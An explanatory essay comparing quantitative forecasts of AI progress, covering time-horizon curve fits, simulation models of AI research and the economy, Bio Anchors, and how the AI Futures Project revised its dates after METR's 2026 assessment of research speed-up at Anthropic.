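Lifland put more weight on a second method, an attempt to list what AIs still lack. It starts with RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks on which METR has also timed people. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated when AI would reach a score of 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human would reach in eight hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6.

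The model then adds the time needed to cross a series of gaps between that benchmark and a company's real work, measured in months at the 2024 pace of progress. Lifland's median was 18 months for moving to longer tasks. He allowed 3 for handling large codebases, 6 for working without tests to check against, 1.4 for juggling several projects, 1.7 for specialised knowledge, 6.9 for becoming fast and cheap enough, and 5.5 for anything he had missed. The simulation draws these times with a positive correlation, because if one gap is hard to cross, the others probably will be too. It then speeds everything up to account for AI's help with research.

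Forecasters at FutureSearch used the same method and got a median of 2032, against late 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic. They allowed 11 months instead of 3 for AI to handle large codebases, and 18 instead of 6 for it to work without feedback. Schwarz's *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* reports that the medians with other considerations included were 2033 for FutureSearch, 2030 for Lifland and 2028 for Jurkovic.

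titotal's main complaint about this method concerned its first step. The write-up showed a logistic curve, which rises steeply and then levels off, fitted to past RE-Bench scores. Where such a curve levels off is very hard to tell from early data. When titotal let the computer choose, the curve had nearly levelled off already. Lifland and Jurkovic had instead assumed a ceiling of about 2.0, and reported that moving it by 0.25 changed the date by only about half a year. But every ceiling they tried was above 1.5. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never reach the target.

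The simulation used a range of dates entered by each forecaster rather than the fitted curve. Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031, several times as wide as the one the curve gave. titotal at first wrote that the write-up had left these ranges out, but retracted the claim when the team pointed to them. The team said the curve had informed the ranges, but agreed that the RE-Bench step had little point and dropped it from its next model.

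A reader quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* objects more generally that people are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires, so new gaps tend to appear once AI has crossed the listed ones. The 5.5 months for "other" gaps are meant to cover this, but nobody has a good way to estimate how many gaps a list leaves out.

### What a few data points can show

titotal drew six curves that each fit METR's 80% horizons reasonably well if the reader accepts a plausible excuse for ignoring some of the points, and endorsed none of them. The table gives the dates at which each reaches the two forecasters' requirements.

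| Curve | 1.5 months | 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Superexponential, each doubling 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027* superexponential, with AI speeding up research | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–2025 pace | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gently accelerating | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| Logistic, levelling off at 10 hours | never | never |

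The *AI 2027* team liked this part of the critique and wrote that it would have suited its own blog. The best AIs in late 2026 could do tasks that take a person about a working week, which rules out the two fastest curves. Progress has still been much faster than METR's long-run trend. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's 2026 update, puts the doubling time since 2024 at about 3.5 months.

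More data have not settled the shape of the trend. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a 2026 reanalysis, fitted four curves to the updated measurements and found that they described the past equally well. The exponential reached a 50% horizon of 125 years in July 2032 on average, and a simple accelerating curve reached it in December 2029. A curve that levels off almost never reached that horizon. The analysis also tried a curve that becomes infinite on some date, but the data did not change the estimate of that date set by the starting assumptions.

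Curves of that last type are called hyperbolic, and the *AI 2027* superexponential is one of them. *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR* reported that a hyperbola fitted METR's data with a third of the exponential's squared error. A reader then fitted both curves with the same code and found that the exponential had the smaller error, 0.107 compared with 0.141. The author acknowledged the mistake.

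*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) instead fitted a logistic curve to the 50% horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and found that growth had begun to slow in June 2025. The logistic curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential.

That comparison is much less impressive than it looks, because the errors are in minutes. Overestimating a two-second horizon tenfold adds about 0.1 to the sum of squared errors, while missing a 160-minute horizon by 10% adds 256. Ge and colleagues fitted the logistic curve to minimise this sum, so it follows the last few models closely. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, so a tenfold error counts the same at any length. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that their curve has not been tested on data outside the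 fit.

The logistic curve's forecast soon proved too low. A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the turning point, so a turning point in mid-2025, when the best AIs had horizons of about two hours, implies a ceiling of around four hours. A month after the paper appeared, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with the low end of the interval above five.

Ge and colleagues also had a better argument, which doesn't depend on that fit. They treat AI ability as the product of two technologies, basic language models and the later training of models to reason step by step, each with its own logistic curve. Several such curves multiplied together can look exponential while new technologies keep arriving. On this view, extending the trend means predicting another breakthrough as big as reasoning, and a forecaster can't learn from an exponential fit whether one is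 coming.

The measurements are also too imprecise to reveal a slight bend in the trend. *How to game the METR plot* notes that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. That interval spans three and a half doublings, or more than a year of progress at 4.5 months per doubling. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes an error in the fitting procedure that had tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, which makes a trend look steeper than it is.

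Even if horizons are measured accurately, their trend could bend for reasons unrelated to the pace of progress. Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so a steadily improving AI would pass through that range quickly and its horizon would seem to accelerate. The leading models passed through it around 2023 and 2024, just before the speed-up that made superexponential growth look plausible. This may explain some of the speed-up, although Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the overall exponential trend.

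### Do horizons have to become infinite?

Since the data are inconclusive, the case for superexponential growth rests on two other arguments. One is that an AI better than people at every coding task would succeed on tasks of any length, so its 80% horizon would be infinite. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so if anyone builds such an AI, growth must at some point have been faster than exponential. METR made the same point in its original paper.

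titotal found the idea of an infinite horizon absurd, since it seems to mean an AI that can do anything a person could do given unlimited time. The AI Futures Project answered that a horizon, as they define it, compares AI with people. An infinite one means only that the AI does at least 80% of tasks of every length as efficiently as a person would. The AI could still fail at many things that are hard for everyone. They admit that its success rate might instead drop below 80% for extremely long tasks, which would leave its horizon finite but huge.

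I find the argument convincing about the end of the curve, but it is little help with the earlier part, which a forecaster needs. Growth could stay exponential from 15 minutes to ten years and bend only afterwards. The team thinks such a late, sudden bend is unlikely, but offers no measurement to rule it out.

The other argument, that later doublings should be easier, does concern the middle of the curve. Someone who can manage a one-year project already has most of the skills needed for a two-year one, such as planning, dividing up the work and noticing mistakes. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks, by contrast, requires many unrelated pieces of knowledge. titotal doubts that this applies to AIs, which learn from examples, because there are far more examples of short tasks than of long ones.

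Lifland tried to put numbers on this intuition without looking at how they would affect the model. His estimates implied that each doubling is about 7% easier than the last for tasks of hours to weeks, and 30% easier for tasks of weeks to years. A constant 10% is therefore too high for measured horizons and too low for longer, unmeasured ones, by his own estimates. He tried other formulas but found none that was both better and as simple, so he kept the constant rate and lowered its median from 10% to 8%.

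He has nevertheless grown more confident in the general shape. By August 2026 he put about 90% on superexponential growth, up from 45%, and told AXRP that the difficulty of setting the curve's exact shape was perhaps the biggest limitation of using time horizons. He added that his belief in an eventual bend hardly depends on past data. His position is consistent, but it means new measurements can do little to change his mind or a critic's until horizons are much longer.

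A simulation can include this disagreement by drawing the curve's shape at random in each run, as the *AI 2027* model did, but the resulting median is hard to interpret. For a ten-year horizon, it falls between the 37 months of one curve and the 73 of the other, and few people who have settled on a shape would choose it. Publishing a separate forecast for each shape, with the probability the modeller gives it, lets readers apply their own probabilities.

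## How do models that simulate AI research or the whole economy work?

Simulation models represent the causes of AI progress. They treat researchers, computing power and software as separate quantities and use formulas to determine how each changes the others. Most also contain a feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. A curve fitted to time horizons only extends a trend, so it would look the same whether companies were about to run out of chips or AI was about to take over most of the research.

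### A model with eight inputs

Thomas Kwa's model for METR is the easiest to follow because it needs only three formulas. The first gives the amount of research done:

research output = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so once AI does half of all research tasks, each remaining task has twice as many people. Kwa assumes that AI does its share so fast that nobody ever waits for it.

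The exponents α and ζ set how much output rises with extra labour and computing. At the middle of Kwa's ranges they are about 0.21 and 0.69, so doubling labour raises output by 16% and doubling computing raises it by 61%. Economists call a formula that multiplies powers of its inputs a Cobb-Douglas function, and METR (2026) describes it as the simplest model of production from more than one input.

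The second formula turns research into better software:

growth rate of S = research output ÷ S^β

S is the software's efficiency, and β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. If β is 0.65, software that is 100 times as efficient needs 20 times as much research to keep improving at the same rate.

The third gives the share of tasks AI can do, which follows a logistic curve:

f = 1 ÷ (1 + (E ÷ (C × S))^v)

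C × S is effective compute, E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how fast that share rises. With v in the middle of its range, a 17-fold increase in effective compute raises the share from 50% to 73%, a second raises it to 88% and a third to 95%, but it never reaches 100%.

A higher f raises research output, which raises S, which in turn raises f, completing the loop. The table shows one run with every input set to the middle of its range.

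| January | Tasks AI can do | Human labour per remaining task, compared with no AI | Yearly gain in software efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 38% | 1.6x | 5.0x |
| 2027 | 59% | 2.4x | 4.3x |
| 2028 | 77% | 4.3x | 4.2x |
| 2029 | 89% | 9x | 4.3x |
| 2030 | 94% | 17x | 3.3x |
| 2031 | 97% | 30x | 2.9x |
| 2032 | 98% | 55x | 2.7x |
| 2033 | 99% | 97x | 2.6x |

In Kwa's model, AI does nearly all the research by the end, yet software improves more slowly than at the start. This is because ideas have become harder to find and Kwa assumes that hiring and computing grow much more slowly from 2029.

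The feedback from AI speeding up its own research also has a modest effect. Freezing AI's help with research at its January 2026 level would delay the point at which AI can do 99% of the tasks by only about nine months. With α at 0.21, even a hundredfold increase in labour multiplies research output by only 2.6. Most of the progress in this run comes from buying more computing power.

### Coding, research taste and the intelligence explosion

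The AI Futures Model has a similar core but treats coding and research judgement as separate skills. Coding labour and computing power determine how many experiments a company can run, while judgement, or "research taste", determines how much it learns from each one. Research effort is the number of experiments multiplied by the amount learned from each.

The AI Futures Project divides the forecast into three stages but uses the same formulas in all of them. In the first stage, AI takes over coding, and the stage ends when the Automated Coder arrives.

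The second stage runs from the Automated Coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher, whose research taste matches that of the best human researcher. This stage is faster if AI already has good research taste when coding is automated, and slower if there is too little computing power to run all the experiments that automated coders can write.

The third stage ends in superintelligence, which the model defines as an AI that outperforms the best human at nearly every mental task by twice the gap between the best human and the median professional. Reaching it quickly usually requires each doubling of AI's effect on research to take less time than the last.

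Whether better taste alone can cause that depends on how fast taste improves compared with how fast research gets harder. In the median case, each doubling of software efficiency requires about 24% more research effort than the last, but the improved AI's taste supplies only about 19% more. As a result, each doubling of AI's effect on research takes 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of simulations, taste improves fast enough for the doublings to get shorter. In the rest, growing computing power can still bring AI to superintelligence, but later.

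The two models differ in several other ways.

| | AI Futures Model | Kwa's model |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 33 | 8 |
| Can AI do every coding task? | Yes | No, it only gets closer |
| Research taste | Separate skill, with about six inputs of its own | Not separate from coding |
| Can plenty of one task make up for a shortage of another? | Slightly | No |
| Labour and computing | Slight complements, so each limits the other | Cobb-Douglas |
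| Can horizons grow superexponentially? | Yes, by assumption | Horizons not used |

The AI Futures Model also uses a logistic curve for the share of coding tasks that are automated, but it allows full automation because its curve levels off at 105% instead of 100%. The curve therefore crosses 100% at about the point where an ordinary logistic curve reaches 95%. The AI Futures Project chose a ceiling above 100% because otherwise people would always remain better at some important coding tasks, which it considers unrealistic. That judgment seems right about the distant future, but Kwa finds the figure of 105% somewhat arbitrary, and nobody has evidence for where the curve should cross 100%.

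Kwa chose most of his simplifications to make progress slower. The exception is Cobb-Douglas, which makes progress faster.

### Adding investment and the wider economy

Both models take computing power and staff numbers as given. In reality, more capable AI attracts more money, which buys more chips. Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model includes this second loop.

Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* starts from Cotra's Bio Anchors, in which better algorithms and bigger training runs eventually supply enough computation for AGI. Davidson makes two main changes. Progress in hardware and software depends on research spending, which rises as AI becomes more valuable. AI also starts to automate work, including AI research, long before it can do everything.

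His best guess was that an AI able to do all cognitive tasks would take 10³⁶ operations to train with 2020 algorithms, and that an AI able to do 20% of them would take a ten-thousandth of that. The model estimates the training requirements for the levels in between. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives three formulas that calculate the output of goods and services, hardware research and software research from labour, capital, computing and the current level of automation. Part of the output goes back into chips and research.

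Davidson used the model mainly to study how long AI would take to get from 20% of tasks to 100%. In the model, AI's help with research shortened this period by a factor of about 2.5. He estimated a 25% chance that it would take less than a year, or 40% if training AGI needed only 10³¹ operations.

With every input at its best guess, the model gives 2040 for AGI, while the median of its Monte Carlo simulation is 2045. AI Futures Project reports that putting newer data into the same formulas brings the model's median forward to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a 2025 review by John Crox, who found that Davidson and Cotra had underestimated growth in effective compute. It was about 12-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold in the model's original settings. Correcting that moves the 2040 date to late 2034. If AI could also already do about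 2.5% of AI research in late 2024, training AGI needs about 5,000 times less computation than Davidson assumed, and the two changes together give late 2028.

The formulas can also contain hidden assumptions. Suppose a user of Davidson's model multiplies his estimate of the computation needed for the hardest tasks by 1,000 but leaves the requirement for 20% of tasks unchanged. The code uses the gap between those two requirements to set the requirements for the easiest tasks, so widening the gap lowers them. AI then reaches 6% of tasks, the point at which investors in the model take notice, about two and a half years earlier. It is implausible that AI would do easy work sooner because hard work is harder, and users can't see from the inputs that the model assumes this.

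Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) puts AI inside a standard model of economic growth. Its first module turns investment into effective compute. Better software improves every chip already in use, while better hardware improves only the chips bought afterwards. Each extra chip also costs more when the whole world is buying at once. The second module turns effective compute into automated work. Training determines which tasks AI can do, and the compute left to run it determines how many "digital workers" there are. A company can partly substitute running compute for training compute, or the reverse. In one example, running an AI with 100 times more compute is worth about 10 times more training. The third module calculates output, some of which pays for more AI.

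GATE sets investment by assuming a benevolent planner who maximises the value of everyone's consumption over time. The modellers therefore don't have to guess how companies compete, but the result is the planner's best level of investment, which may be far from what nervous shareholders would fund. An optional setting adds uncertainty about how much computing power automation requires, which would probably lower investment. GATE leaves out productivity growth unrelated to AI and any new tasks that appear as old ones are automated.

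### When the slowest input sets the pace

One formula matters a great deal in all these models. It decides whether plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of another. Suppose AI multiplies a company's research labour by 1,000 while its computing power stays the same. The general formula, which economists call constant elasticity of substitution (CES), is:

output = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × computing^ρ)^(1/ρ)

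Labour and computing both start at 1, and the equal weights are illustrative. ρ measures how well one input can replace the other.

| Assumption | 10x labour | 1,000x labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes (ρ = 1) | 5.5x | 500x | no limit |
| Cobb-Douglas (ρ = 0) | 3.2x | 32x | no limit |
| AI Futures Model's median (ρ = −0.15) | 2.9x | 13x | 100x |
| Strong complements (ρ = −1) | 1.8x | 2x | 2x |
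| The scarcer input sets the pace | 1x | 1x | 1x |

The AI Futures Model's formula and Cobb-Douglas give nearly the same result when labour grows tenfold relative to computing. Kwa defends using Cobb-Douglas because that ratio changes only 10- to 100-fold in the period he models. At 1,000-fold the results differ by more than a factor of two, and as labour grows without limit, output reaches a ceiling in the AI Futures Model but not in Cobb-Douglas. The choice of formula therefore matters little for forecasting when AI takes over coding, but it matters a lot for forecasting how fast superintelligence follows.

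The results also depend on how well one task can substitute for another. Kwa assumes that no task can, so if AI does 90% of them instantly, people work only 10 times as fast overall because they must still do the other 10%. The AI Futures Model allows slight substitution (ρ = −2), which raises the gain to 32x under the same conditions because researchers can rearrange their work to need less of whatever is scarce.

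The choice of σ sometimes makes almost no difference. METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* shows this for Kwa's 2.8x speed-up, which came from the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic. If coding and other work are complements, people spend less time coding once it becomes fast, so each hour of coding must have sped up by more than eight times to produce that much code. But a given increase in coding speed also contributes less overall, and the two effects nearly cancel. This stability comes from starting with measured output, so forecasts that start from a guess about future labour don't have it.

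Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that progress at Anthropic roughly doubled although training compute grew no faster than before. That counts against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps. He thinks it is little evidence for or against the more moderate view that computing caps the speed-up at several times today's pace. If Tadepalli is right that Anthropic's computing for experiments grew faster, the evidence is weaker still.

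This is structural uncertainty, meaning doubt about the formulas and causal links themselves. Tadepalli points to another case, where the AI Futures Model goes from an AI that is superhuman at AI research to one that beats experts at nearly everything. People who expect slow progress often dispute that step, because an AI might need data from outside computing that it can't generate itself. The modellers call their own translation from research skills to general skills very rough.

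### Stocks, agents and *The Limits to Growth*

Models like Kwa's and Davidson's belong to the tradition of system dynamics, whether or not they are labeled that way. Jay Forrester, an engineer at MIT, developed system dynamics in the 1950s. It describes a system as stocks, such as a population or a fleet of chips, and flows that increase or reduce them. Feedback arises when a stock affects its own flow.

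The most famous model of this kind was World3, which Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and colleagues (1972) used for *The Limits to Growth*. It linked population, industry, food, pollution and non-renewable resources. In the standard run, growth continued until resources became scarce, and then industry and population collapsed during the twenty-first century. With twice the resources, pollution caused the collapse instead.

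*Models of Doom* (1973), a critique from the University of Sussex, objected that the model let population and industry grow exponentially but not technology. Adding steady yearly improvements in resources, recycling and pollution control could postpone the collapse indefinitely, so the forecast depended on the assumption about technology. Half a century of data has not settled which assumption is right. Gaya Herrington (2021) compared several World3 scenarios with what had happened and found that the two best fits were one in which pollution causes a collapse and one in which technology prevents it.

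System dynamics treats a group as one quantity, whereas agent-based simulation represents each person or company separately, gives each a rule for acting, and computes the overall result from their actions. The agent-based approach suits AI because the leading companies compete. Kwa's model leaves out that competition, and GATE replaces it with a planner. Existing agent-based models of AI are small and abstract, and they have been used more to study safety than to forecast dates.

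Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built an early model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) and solved it mathematically instead of simulating it. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. In the model, disaster becomes more likely when there are more teams, when they are more hostile to one another, and when they know more about one another's abilities.

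The Anh Han and colleagues (2020), in *To Regulate or Not*, modelled a population of developers who tend to copy the most successful strategy. Some always take precautions, some never do, and some take them only while their rivals do. In short races, the developers who ignored safety won and left everyone else worse off. In some long races, society did better if developers took more risks, so the same regulation could help in one race and harm in another. Theodor Cimpeanu and colleagues (2022) then put developers in networks. When a few had far more connections than the rest, developers' interests conflicted less with society's, and regulators could do a lot by influencing those few.

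These findings identify which facts matter, such as the length of the race, but they can't show whether a particular rule would work in 2027. Nobody has estimated the payoffs from real companies, and real companies don't simply copy the most successful strategy. An agent-based model also needs a rule for every kind of agent, so it has more untested assumptions than a model with one formula for the industry.

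### How much detail is worth having?

Kwa argues that large models can be more sensitive to their assumptions, can fit past data too closely, and are harder to understand. But a small model can't answer questions about anything it leaves out, and Kwa's leaves out research taste. The AI Futures Model also has gaps, since it doesn't include robots or chip factories that AI could run. Lifland adjusted for this by hand in December 2025. The model gave a 43% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within three years, and his own estimate was 60%.

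In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher in two ways. First, they extended the recent growth in research taste in a straight line, which gave July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty in the inputs. Second, they ran the full AI Futures Model and kept only the runs in which AI was already speeding up progress 1.7x that month. The median date in those runs was February 2027, earlier mainly because AI in them already had better research taste and went on to speed up its own development. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2x in May, which implies slower growth since then, the date moved later.

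Filtering in this way uses all the model's detail, but under 4% of even Kokotajlo's runs had met the first condition. The surviving runs are unusual, and they keep the formulas that made the real speed-up look so unlikely, so filtering doesn't fix any error in them. For dating a milestone a year or two away, the straight line is easier to check and probably about as good. The full model is worth its complexity for questions such as how much a cap on computing power would slow AI down, because the straight line doesn't include computing power.

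## How have the best-known forecasts changed since publication?

Ajeya Cotra published Bio Anchors in 2020, so it has been tested against events for longer than any other major model of AI's future. Bio Anchors estimates when somebody could afford to train a transformative AI, one with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Nobody knew how much computation that would take, so Cotra estimated it from biology.

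Cotra's comparisons, or anchors, gave very different answers. A human brain performs very roughly 10²⁴ operations between birth and adulthood. Evolving that brain took something like 10⁴¹, counting the nervous systems of all the animals along the way. Cotra gave 65% of the weight to anchors between those extremes, based on artificial neural networks of about the brain's size trained on tasks of various lengths. She gave 5% to the childhood anchor, 10% to evolution, and 10% to the possibility that none of the anchors was enough.

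She then estimated when the largest training run would reach each amount. She assumed that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years and that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. She also assumed that the biggest training budget would be $1 billion in 2025 and double every two years until it reached a fixed share of the economy. Combining the anchors gave a median of about 2050.

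Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that we can infer almost nothing about how much one needs from how much the other uses. He also noted that the roboticist Hans Moravec had tried a similar method in 1988 and arrived at 2010. The AI Futures Project thinks the method has a surprisingly good record, because Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used it around 2000 and got dates in the late 2020s. Moravec, who later changed his date to 2040, was wrong about 2010, and the other two dates have not yet arrived, so the record doesn't seem to favour either side much.

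In 2022 Cotra moved her own median to about 2040. The only new data behind the change was AI's fast progress since her original forecast. She had also lowered the threshold she was forecasting to an AI that could automate research, and she gave more weight to the anchors that assume training on short tasks is enough.

Later reviewers have found more fault with her trends than with her biology. John Crox's 2025 review, which put growth in effective compute at about 12-fold a year where Davidson's model had 2.5-fold, applies to Cotra's forecast too. Her assumption about algorithms amounts to an improvement of 1.3-fold to 1.4-fold a year, and Thomas Kwa put the real rate at 5-fold by early 2026. At 2.5-fold a year, thirty years of growth multiplies effective compute by about 10¹². At 12-fold a year that takes eleven years, which would turn 2050 into 2031. (This is only a rough check, because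 growth in her model was not constant.)

Faster growth also makes the choice of biological anchor matter less. The childhood and evolution anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, which takes 43 years to cover at the slower rate and 16 at the faster one. Yudkowsky was right that the anchors couldn't pin down a date, but a forecaster with a poor anchor and the right growth rate would have done better than one with a good anchor and the wrong growth rate.

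The time-horizon forecast that Cotra made in January 2026 missed in the same direction.

### Three revisions in nine months

The AI Futures Project revised its forecast of the Automated Coder three times between December 2025 and August 2026.

| Published | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | mid-2032 | Corrected formulas |
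| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | New measurements |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods, with a small effect |

The December model put full coding automation 3 to 5 years later than the model behind *AI 2027*. With Lifland's median inputs, the older model predicted the Superhuman Coder in January 2027 if time horizons grew superexponentially, or September 2028 if they grew exponentially. The new model predicted December 2031. The AI Futures Project broke down the larger, five-year gap into its parts.

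| Change | Delay | Type |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps research less before the Superhuman Coder arrives | about 2 years | Bug and structure |
| Research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour | about 1 year | Structure |
| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | about 1 year | Inputs |
| New estimates, mostly for the time-horizon trend | about 1 year | Data and inputs |

The bug was the missing subtraction that titotal had found. It explains half of the fall in how much AI is estimated to help on the way to the Superhuman Coder. That fall accounts for two years of the five-year delay. The rest of the fall came from allowing for ideas getting harder to find, so the bug accounts for less than one of the five years.

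New data account for even less of the change. The 80% time horizon had grown more slowly than Lifland's earlier inputs predicted, which added about 0.6 years. The dates changed mostly because the forecasters found errors in their own model, not because AI had progressed more slowly than they expected.

Kokotajlo felt that the Automated Coder could not be more than five years away, which conflicted with the corrected model. He decided that his intuition was probably wrong and mostly followed the model. He also suspected that time horizons had grown so fast since 2024 because companies were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. They couldn't keep expanding it at that rate, so he thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not.

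By April the AI Futures Project had added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which continued the fast growth. It had also switched to a new version of METR's measurements, in which the past trend was steeper. That second change came from better measurement of past progress, not from new progress in AI.

In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland both adopted a faster trend, but only Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need. Their medians still moved by similar amounts, so most of the revision seems to have come from the faster trend, which is a good reason to revise a forecast.

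In August the AI Futures Project changed the structure again by adding the uplift and revenue methods. For the revenue method, they related the leading AI company's sales to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks. Sales had grown tenfold for every 15 points, and the index was rising by about 15 points a year. They expected sales growth to slow soon, so they used a current rate of 5-fold to 7-fold a year. They also guessed what annual sales would accompany an Automated Coder.

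This was more useful than the project's earlier revenue calculation, which projected that sales would grow 4.1-fold a year, from $20 billion to $100 trillion at the end of 2031. It left out any slowdown in data centre construction and any speed-up from AI research. The newer version can include both, but it still leaves out changes in profit margins and in how much computing power companies devote to customers.

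Two less visible changes in August affect comparisons with older dates. The modellers began to simulate the training run that any software improvement needs before it takes effect, which slowed their takeoff forecasts. They also decided to assume in their forecasts that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Until then the forecasters had not agreed on whether to allow for government action to slow AI down, so some earlier dates may have included a reason for delay that dates published since August leave out.

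*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated progress at roughly 65% of the *AI 2027* scenario's pace. Later data raised the estimate to 75%, the figure Kokotajlo used in August.

### METR's visit to Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had spent eleven weeks at the company. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

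METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' ability on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3x or 3x. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025.

The main public evidence is a trend line through scores on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x). Other methods gave estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4x. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

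Outsiders can't check the rest because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR added that much of this evidence was ambiguous, so seeing it might not settle the matter.

Anthropic's estimates give METR's figure some support. The company reported publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the central estimate in the private version of that report was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97x from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. But these estimates also come from Anthropic's data, so they are not independent of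 METR's.

### From 2x to 1.7x, and from 1.7x to 10x

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues translated METR's findings into a 1.7x acceleration caused by AI. A simple way to get this figure is to multiply the part of METR's 1.9x acceleration above 1x by AI's 80% share, then add 1, which gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7x. Other readings of the same assessment give quite different numbers.

| Pace of progress | Share due to AI | Acceleration due to AI |
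|---|---|---|
| 3x, the top of METR's range | 80% | 2.6x |
| 1.9x, the main trend line | 80% | 1.7x |
| 1.9x | 50% | 1.45x |
| 1.4x, with all developers | 80% | 1.3x |
| 1.3x, the bottom of METR's range | 80% | 1.2x |

The reading matters a great deal, because even Kokotajlo's distribution had put the chance of 1.7x at under 4%. A speed-up of 1.2x or 1.3x would have been unremarkable. Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15x to 1.3x for the year, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI improving itself.

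An overall speed-up of this size requires a much larger speed-up of researchers, as the steps behind Cotra's 10x estimate show. Cotra now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. If training compute grows no faster than before, software has to supply all of the extra growth. Software that used to provide between half and two-thirds of progress must then improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Cotra treats labour and experiments as equally important to better software, so a speed-up of labour speeds up software by only its square root. She widened the range to 2x to 3x to allow for uncertainty, squared it to get 4x to 9x, and from that reached 10x.

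Errors compound at each step of the calculation. A 1.5x improvement in software would need only 2.25x more labour, so even a moderate overestimate at the start produces a huge one at the end.

### What the forecasters changed

In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. In November Lifland and colleagues all expected one in 2027, and estimated a 35% to 65% chance that some AI would match top human experts at nearly every mental task before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

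| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Full AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that reach 1.7x | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in how much uplift each ECI point brings | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | late 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson, if AI can keep speeding up its own software research | some time in 2027 |
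| Staff's own estimates of uplift | mid-2028 |

The extrapolations mostly leave out any further acceleration as AI takes over more research, so their dates would be too late if that acceleration happens. But the self-reported uplift may be inflated. Nearly all the evidence also comes from Anthropic, so if METR has misread the company, several of these dates are wrong for the same reason.

New data prompted the November revision and exposed a fault in the model that nobody has confidently located. The forecasters' own methods suggest some possible explanations. The forecasters found that the uplift from each additional ECI point must have been growing recently, but in the three-input forecast the part of the uplift above 1x grows at a steady rate. The simulated runs that did reach 1.7x usually had AI with the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026, so the inputs for taste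 may also have been too low.

The August model's starting pace may also have been too slow. It had the ECI rising by 15 points a year. METR's line for Anthropic rises by about 29 a year on AECI, according to dprkay (2026) in *dprkay's Shortform*, a comment thread on LessWrong.

The December correction also looks different now. It lowered the estimate of how much AI helps before it can fully automate coding, which was the largest single cause of the five-year delay. Lifland and colleagues calculate that a 1.7x acceleration in November 2026 is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The correction was still justified, because the code contained a bug and ideas get harder to find. But if METR is right, fixing those faults exposed another error that had biased the forecast in the opposite direction.

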